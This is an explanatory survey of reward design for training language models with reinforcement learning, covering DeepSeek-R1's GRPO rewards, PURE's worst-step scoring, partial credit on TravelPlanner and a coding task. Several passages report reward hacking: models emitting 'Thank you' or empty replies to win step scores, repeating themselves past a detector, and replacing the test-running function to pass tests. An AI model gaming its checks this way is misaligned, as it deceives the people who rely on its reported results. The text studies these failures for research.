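The Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to use step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that learned to work through hard problems at length. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no human examples of how to reason. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between specified tags.

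A program could check both parts. In maths, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and in programming its code had to pass a set of tests. To make reliable tests, DeepSeek used another language model to write programs that generated test inputs. The team discarded tests that correct solutions failed, then selected those that caught solutions known to be wrong.

The training algorithm, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers each time, and the algorithm calculated an advantage for each:

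advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only four are correct, and the correct ones earn 2 while the others earn 1. The average is 1.25, and the advantages are 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. These advantages would be the same without the format reward. The format reward therefore stops influencing training once the model always uses the right format, and nobody has to lower its weight.

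If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and have the same format, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. R1-Zero's base model was good enough to avoid this in many cases. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. On a problem with that success rate, 93% of 16-answer groups would contain at least one correct answer. The share would be lower on very hard problems, but training still raised the AIME score to 77.9%.

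*DeepSeek-R1* avoids neural reward models in reasoning tasks because the team found that the model being trained tends to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also abandoned an early attempt to use process reward models, partly because in general reasoning it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

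R1-Zero's success shows that a capable model can learn to reason without step scores, but not that well-designed step scores would have made R1-Zero worse or slower.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. Unlike a shaping term, the reward encouraged something DeepSeek wanted for its own sake, readable reasoning, so DeepSeek had no reason to fade it out once the model could solve the problems.

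DeepSeek also used learned reward models for questions where a program can't check the answer. One model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, scored helpfulness, and another, trained on 106,000 labelled examples, scored safety. DeepSeek applied these rewards only during the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Designers usually apply a shaping term early and then remove it, whereas DeepSeek introduced its most exploitable rewards late, which gave the model little time to exploit them.

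### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues argue that the main problem is adding up the step scores. Designers who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers usually rate each answer by its worst step, because one mistake can ruin a solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the sum, so several good steps can outweigh a fatal mistake. PURE, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, also scores answers by their worst step during training.

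The table uses invented scores for a wrong solution, with no discounting.

| Step | Score | Return from the sum | Return from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Set up the equation | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Make a mistake in the algebra | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| State the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the return is the sum of the step rewards, the planning step has the highest return even though the solution fails. Using the lowest step reward instead gives every step up to the mistake the same low return, and the steps after it get 0. Padding the solution with easy steps then doesn't increase the return, because it can't raise the lowest reward.

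PURE implements this by multiplying each score by a weight before adding them up:

weight = exp(−score / T) / (sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps)

With T = 0.1, as Cheng and colleagues used, the mistake in the table receives 99.9% of the weight. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

Three Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 8,000 maths problems. One version of each model was rewarded only for correct answers, and a second received only step scores. A third received step scores on every problem and a correct-answer reward on a random tenth of them. The table gives the average accuracy over five maths tests.

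| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Step scores and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores instead, training collapsed at training step 25, even with a tenth of the answers. By training step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 30%, well below its level before training. Models trained on the worst step's score reached the same accuracy as with the correct-answer reward in about 30% of the training steps.

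Most of the five-point lead that the best-known figure, 53.3%, has over rewarding correct answers alone comes from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. These scores are consistent with a test of only 40 problems, which would make the difference nine correct answers. On the other four tests, the lead averages 0.6 points. The results for the other two models are stronger evidence for combining the rewards, since their average leads on those four tests are about 3.5 points.

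PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With step scores alone, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model began to hack them at around training step 270. It replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so it gave these openings a high score although no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Because they report the best saved version of each model, their accuracy figures don't include the damage from later hacking.

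Adding the correct-answer reward on a tenth of the problems stopped this. It was not enough in another run, in which the experimenters doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that still ended with the right result, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

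A different mistake led a model to put its whole answer into one step. The experimenters had subtracted an average step score from the reward at each step, which penalised answers with more steps. Changing how they calculated this average fixed the problem.

### Dense and sparse rewards for a travel agent

Partial credit doesn't require a process reward model when ordinary code can check parts of the outcome. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several levels of partial credit on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A customer might ask for a seven-day trip to three cities in Texas for two people, with a $5,000 budget, no flights and rooms that allow smoking. The model uses six search tools to find transport, restaurants, hotels and attractions in a local database and then writes an itinerary.

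A plan succeeds only if it passes every check. Eight common-sense rules cover things like not visiting the same restaurant twice and not inventing a hotel. The customer's own requirements form a second group. The four rewards differed in how much they gave for partial success:

- The dense reward added up the fraction of rules met in each group, a bonus for completing each group, and a reward for overall success.
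- The semi-sparse reward left out the fractions.
- The sparse reward was 1 for a successful plan and 0 otherwise.
- The dense-to-sparse reward used the dense version for two passes through the training data, the semi-sparse version for two and the sparse version for the last one.

Suppose two failed plans each meet three of a customer's four requirements. The first breaks one common-sense rule and the second breaks none.

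| Reward | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.875 + 0.75 = 1.625 | 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 |
| Semi-sparse | 0 | 1 |
| Sparse | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues trained with GRPO, generating eight plans for each request. With this algorithm, partial credit can have a large effect when every plan fails. If seven failed plans earn 0.75 and the eighth earns 0.875, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only success. Multiplying all the partial credit by 0.1 wouldn't change this number, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor. Gradually lowering the weight of partial credit therefore has no effect in such a group until the weight reaches 0.

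The models were Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they were trained to imitate 1,198 successful plans by a stronger model. This stage was very important for the sparse reward, because the original models succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Afterwards, the smallest model succeeded 6.9% of the time. At that rate, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success if all requests were equally hard.

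Reinforcement learning then used 1,000 other requests, and the test had 1,000 more. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Dense to sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from moving from dense to sparse rewards, that the largest does best with the dense reward throughout, and that a purely sparse reward is never the best choice. Much of this is within the range of chance. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points:

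√(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000) = 0.015

The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a gap must exceed roughly 4.3 points to be distinguished from noise. At 1.5B, the dense, sparse and dense-to-sparse rewards score within 1.8 points of one another, and only the 4.8-point gap between dense-to-sparse and semi-sparse is large enough. At 3B, no gap is large enough. At 7B, the dense reward's 5.8-point lead over the dense-to-sparse reward is large enough, but its 1.9-point lead over the sparse reward is not.

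That leaves two clear gaps out of 18 possible comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The calculation also omits differences between training runs, which would make the scores more uncertain. However, all the models answered the same requests, so a request-by-request analysis might detect smaller differences.

The evidence is somewhat better that the effect of removing partial credit depends on the model's size. The dense-to-sparse reward was 1.8 points better than the dense reward at 1.5B and 5.8 points worse at 7B. The 7.6-point difference between these results is about 2.5 times its standard error. This goes against the simple expectation that a stronger model needs partial credit less. The experiment doesn't show why, and removing partial credit more slowly might have given a different result.

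The choice of algorithm and the difficulty of the training requests made a larger difference than the reward. At 1.5B parameters, replacing GRPO with ARPO, an algorithm that explores more when the model is uncertain, raised success with the semi-sparse reward from 30.1% to 37.5%. At 3B, training only on hard requests led to 25.9% success, while training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests led to 49.9%. The easy requests let the model succeed early in training without any change to the reward.

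### Success on one task and losses on others

Wu and colleagues also tested the travel-trained models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search tool. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
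| Dense to sparse | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The dense reward produced the best 7B travel planner, but that model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% after it, with a drop on all seven question sets. Wu and colleagues think very detailed rewards made the model fit the travel task too closely.

The density of the reward can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the sparse reward, which gave no partial credit, also reduced the 7B model's accuracy, to 38.7%. The dense reward also more than doubled the 1.5B model's accuracy. A designer who wants a general-purpose model should therefore test it on other tasks after training with any of these rewards, since the drop would not have shown up in the task reward alone.

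### Partial credit and hacking in coding

Partial credit does not always stop a model from learning to cheat, even though an honest attempt that fails can still earn something. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on a programming task that gave a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests, and it learned to do so when nothing penalised cheating.

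Partial credit may not help, because cheating code can earn it too. Suppose code earns 3 for passing the tests and another 0.5 for compiling, all the code compiles, and an honest attempt passes the tests 20% of the time. With partial credit, an honest attempt earns 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.1 on average and cheating earns 3.5. Without it, they earn 0.6 and 3, so cheating is ahead by 2.4 in both cases. Partial credit would narrow the gap only if honest attempts earned it and cheating ones didn't, but a training program that could tell them apart could withhold the reward from cheating attempts altogether.
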